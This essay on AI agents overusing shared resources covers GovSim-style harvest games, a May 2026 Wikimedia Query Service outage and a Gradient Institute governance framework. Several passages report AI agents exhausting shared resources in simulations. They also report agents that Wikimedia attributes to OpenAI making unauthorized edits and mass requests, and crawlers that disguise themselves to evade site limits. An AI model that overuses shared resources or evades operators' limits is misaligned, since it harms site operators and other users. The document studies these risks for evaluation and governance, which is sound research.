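Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues modeled their game on community batteries. Stored electricity doesn't grow on its own, but they added regrowth that depends on the stock so that they could measure a threshold. They describe the game as an alignment evaluation, not a simulator of power flows. They expect the same problem with compute and rate-limited services where "present use changes later availability", but ordinary processor time doesn't meet that condition.

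Volunteer time may be the closest match to the resource in a harvest game. If AI agents send software maintainers more bug reports than they can read, the backlog is congestion. But if tired maintainers quit, fewer remain to review work and train newcomers, so the group may recover slowly or not at all. To distinguish congestion from depletion, a researcher would have to check whether the number of active maintainers recovers after the excess reports stop.

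### What happened to Wikimedia's servers

In slides for an internet engineering meeting, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that its bandwidth use had risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots also cause 65% of its most expensive traffic, according to a Wikimedia post republished by The Signpost (2025). IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?* reports that this is nearly double their share of page traffic. Bot traffic is more expensive because crawlers go through everything, whereas human readers often request pages that a nearby cache can supply cheaply.

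This steady load leaves less capacity for surges. When former US president Jimmy Carter died, so many people looked for pictures and videos that pages loaded slowly for some of them.

A more serious overload began on 7 May 2026, when scrapers (programs that collect data in bulk) flooded the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from Wikimedia's free database of facts. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which relays the foundation's incident report. Engineers restricted the heaviest users they could identify on 8 May, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had searched a sample of one request in 128, and one scraper did not appear in it. They found that scraper in the full logs on 11 May. Timeouts returned to their normal rate once they restricted it, according to the engineers' public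 ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026).

The fall in timeouts is typical of congestion, but some of the damage lasted longer. The overloaded database had also rejected updates from Wikimedia's own software, so its information fell behind. Six servers gave answers more than 20 hours out of date, and engineers had to take servers out of service to let them catch up. The backlog remained after the load fell, as a depleted stock would remain low after harvesting fell. However, the servers caught up completely, whereas the lake can't recover once too few fish remain. There is also no sign in the ticket that a longer backlog made the servers slower.

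The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) attributes millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of database queries to agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated. The foundation says only that this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage in May, and the engineers' ticket doesn't mention OpenAI. NDTV's *Wikipedia Operator Says OpenAI's Rogue Agents Possibly Tied To Data Service Disruption* reports that OpenAI replied that it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. The query service was also fragile because it depends on database software whose development ended in 2018.

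High demand is enough to explain these events. Copying an article doesn't use it up, so a crawler has no reason to rush to reach it before a rival. When a server is busy, a crawler may still get a larger share of the responses by sending more requests. That would be a social dilemma, but one without a stock that can run out. The published evidence doesn't show crawlers speeding up because others did, however. Competition between AI companies may increase the total demand for data, but that is different from agents taking more because they expect others to take what is left.

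According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026), older search-engine bots followed a norm of slowing down when a server began returning errors, and the search engines sent visitors back to the sites. Many newer bots send requests as fast as they can and are disguised as ordinary browsers. Their operators have less reason to protect a site once they have copied it.

Wikipedia's contributors are a more plausible counterpart to the fish than its servers. Wikimedia says that extraction is growing while fewer people contribute back. If readers get Wikipedia's content from a chatbot and never visit the site, fewer of them may become editors, and poorer articles could then attract fewer readers. Human page views fell by 8% in a year, according to Daily Dot's *It's really not fair*, and Wikimedia attributes this to changing search habits. But page views are only an indirect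 sign of how many people edit. Slowing the crawlers down wouldn't bring readers back, because chatbots would still answer their questions.

### What the games leave out

Even where a resource regrows as fish do, deployed agents would use it under conditions that the games leave out. Some of these omissions make overuse look more likely than it would be in real use, and others make it look less likely.

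**Unclear rules and payoffs.** GovSim's agents are told how fast the fish reproduce and how many are left. An agent that looks up facts for a user may have no indication that it shares a server. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may overlook sustainability entirely unless somebody makes it an explicit goal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments with people in which uncertainty about the stock and differences between users both increased overharvesting, and they acknowledge that their own game has neither. In these respects, the games probably understate overuse. But most of them reward every extra fish or apple, whereas an agent that needs three facts can stop after three, so in this respect they overstate overuse.

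In most GovSim groups, all five agents are copies of one model with the same instructions. Agents that work for competing companies have less reason to expect restraint from one another, so these tests may understate how much they would overuse a shared resource. The tests can also overstate overuse, because copies tend to make the same mistake in the same month, before any of them can correct it.

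Nobody owns the lake in the basic game, so collapse is more likely than on many real systems, where owners can limit or charge users. Wikimedia blocks or slows about a quarter of all automated requests, up to billions a day, and sells high-volume access. But some crawlers rent home internet connections to hide among ordinary readers, and where owners can't identify users, real conditions are closer to the game. Blunt limits can also affect the wrong people. Novaknown reports that a hasty block in January 2026 stopped a user whose program made two requests an hour. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies at least to make their systems easy for website owners to identify, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026).

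**Outside options.** An agent that could catch 10 tonnes a month somewhere else could empty the lake and keep the same monthly income, so the threat of collapse would no longer deter it. But alternatives can also save the lake if agents switch before the stock runs low. The results could therefore be biased in either direction, depending on how early agents switch.

When agents share several resources, they may let one recover while they use another, or they may exhaust them one after another. A game with a single lake can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well agents would preserve several resources. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) attempts to study this with a game in which each participant is also a local resource pool and the pools overlap. A fair allocation may then depend on a pool's position in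 the network as well as on its stock.

**Entry and exit.** GovSim's standard runs have no newcomers to take what the others saved, so they probably understate overuse in systems that new agents can join. Agents that can leave are also harder to deter. If an agent has the same chance of finishing its task every month, the lake's threshold of 5/6 means that the threat of collapse deters it only if it expects to stay at least six months on average, even if it is perfectly patient. An agent that can return under a new name also escapes removal and a bad reputation.

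People can stop agents or change their instructions, so games without human supervision may overstate the risk of collapse. But people may be slow to intervene. In May 2026, Wikimedia's engineers took four days to find a scraper they had missed. A supervisor who approves each request separately may not help, because each request can look harmless even when the total does not.

None of the harvest studies measures how large these effects are, so a survival rate in a game can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents would ruin a resource.

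### An inference from GovSim to organisations

The framework by Reid and colleagues is meant to guide such deployments. The Australian government's industry department commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, which published it in August 2026. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents governed by several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet without a central authority. They discuss the overuse of shared resources under the second heading and cite GovSim as a demonstration.

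GovSim supports the claim that language models can exhaust a resource even when a sustainable strategy is available. It is weaker evidence about agents from different organisations, because the agents in each of its standard groups were identical. It is also weaker evidence about current models, because several newer ones do better. Reid and colleagues describe its instructions as neutral, but the fishery prompt told agents to maximise their long-run income.

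None of the three examples in the framework clearly has the regrowth that makes GovSim a harvest game. In the API example, a single organisation gives its team of agents a shared pool of credits. The organisation could instead give each agent a separate allowance, so that an agent that overspent would stall only its own task. The example is realistic, but it requires no agreement between organisations.

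Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint doesn't work well because organisations whose agents hold back lose out to those whose agents don't. GovSim's ordinary games can't test this. Commons Harvest supports it better, because greedy strangers there exploited agents that had learned to take turns among themselves. But those agents couldn't sign contracts or complain to the strangers' employers, as organisations can.

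The framework recommends usage limits, joint tests in simulation, and automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high. It advises operators to keep the slowdown trigger secret so that agents can't exploit it. Secrecy has a drawback, because many GovSim groups lasted longer once their agents knew the safe limit. An operator could avoid this by telling each agent its safe share and hiding only the slowdown trigger.

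Evidence that agents can fail in this way is enough to justify an easy precaution such as a usage limit, but not to predict how often they will fail. Reid and colleagues caution that experience with human workers is a poor guide to how common such failures will be. An AI agent may not know an organisation's standards of conduct, faces no real consequences for breaking them, and can misread a task in ways that a person never would. The framework also leaves out cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, such as when crawler operators deliberately evade a site's limits.

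### From simulated players to real people

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) provides the best evidence that a solution found in a simulated commons can work outside the simulation. The researchers trained a program to allocate a shared resource to simulated people, then tested it on real people.

In the game, a manager hands out units from a pool of up to 200 to four players each round. Each player keeps some and returns the rest to the pool, where the returned units grow by 40%. If the pool reaches zero, it never recovers. When the manager always divides the whole pool equally, a player that returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool but can expect only 0.35 back. If the manager hands out a full pool, the players must return about 71% of it to refill the pool.

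The researchers first recorded several hundred games between people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained the manager on these simulated players by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the total amount players kept. In the first experiment, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, 40 under each of four managers. The players didn't know that the game would last 40 rounds.

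| Manager | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Pool lasted and all four players were still active |
|---|---|---|
| Gives equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Averages the equal and proportional rules | 30% | 30% |
| Gives shares in proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 65% | Probably 55% |

The last figure is uncertain because the paper gives it as 55% of the 26 games that lasted, which would be 14.3 games, whereas 55% of all 40 games is exactly 22.

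The trained manager sustained the pool in only two more games than the proportional rule did. Its main advantage was that players kept about 150% more in total and the total was split more equally among them, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing once never received anything again. The trained manager usually excluded such a player for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured the players who returned most when the pool was low.

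Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a simple rule. The manager divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where

w = (R/200)²²

and R is the size of the pool. With a full pool, everybody gets the same. At 180 units, w is only about 0.10, so the manager divides about nine-tenths of the pool according to what players returned.

In the second experiment, people kept about as much under this rule as under the trained manager. The third experiment had 80 groups for each manager. A retrained version of the trained manager produced a larger total than the simple rule but divided it less equally, and players preferred the simple rule. In the fourth, groups played three games in a row. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the retrained manager and fell under the proportional rule, so the benefit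 wasn't limited to inexperienced players.

Koster and colleagues showed transfer from simulated players to real people in the same game with the same payoffs, but not to a real resource such as a fishery. They note that all the participants came from the UK and the US, that players couldn't draw freely from the pool, and that the same principles might not work in more natural settings.

The study also provides no evidence that autonomous AI agents limit what they take, because the AI allocated the resource and people decided how much to return. An engineer could use the same approach to develop quotas for AI agents, running the simulation with copies of the actual models instead of imitations of people. But the simulation might become unreliable whenever a company changed a model or its instructions. Temporary exclusion would fail if agents could return under another identity.

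### Evidence from real systems

To show that deployed agents overharvest, a researcher would need logs that link each request to an agent, its operator and its task, and record how much of the resource was available before and after. If agents with the same task take more when others do, competition may be part of the cause, although a shared event such as breaking news could raise everyone's demand at once. If the resource recovers slowly after the load ends, it behaves more like the lake than like a busy road.

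The logs need to be complete. In a random sample of one request in 128, a source that sends 100 resource-intensive queries has about a 46% chance of not appearing. A scraper that spreads its queries over many addresses could therefore look insignificant even if it overloads the service.

A staged trial could separate competition from high demand more directly. A company could give five agents similar tasks each day, with a shared pool of 500 real API credits on some days and 100 credits each on others, in random order. If the agents spend equally fast either way, high demand is the simpler explanation. If they spend faster from the shared pool, sharing has changed their behaviour. On a third set of days, unused credits could double overnight up to a limit, which would make the trial a harvest game in which real work depends on the credits.

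The company should then repeat the trial with agents from other organisations and let some of them join or leave partway through. It should report how many tasks the agents finish as well as whether the credits last, since agents could preserve the pool by doing very little. Even if 30 independent days passed without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% a day. The trial would support conclusions only about the models, tasks and quotas it used, and trials on other systems would be needed to show whether those conclusions hold more widely.
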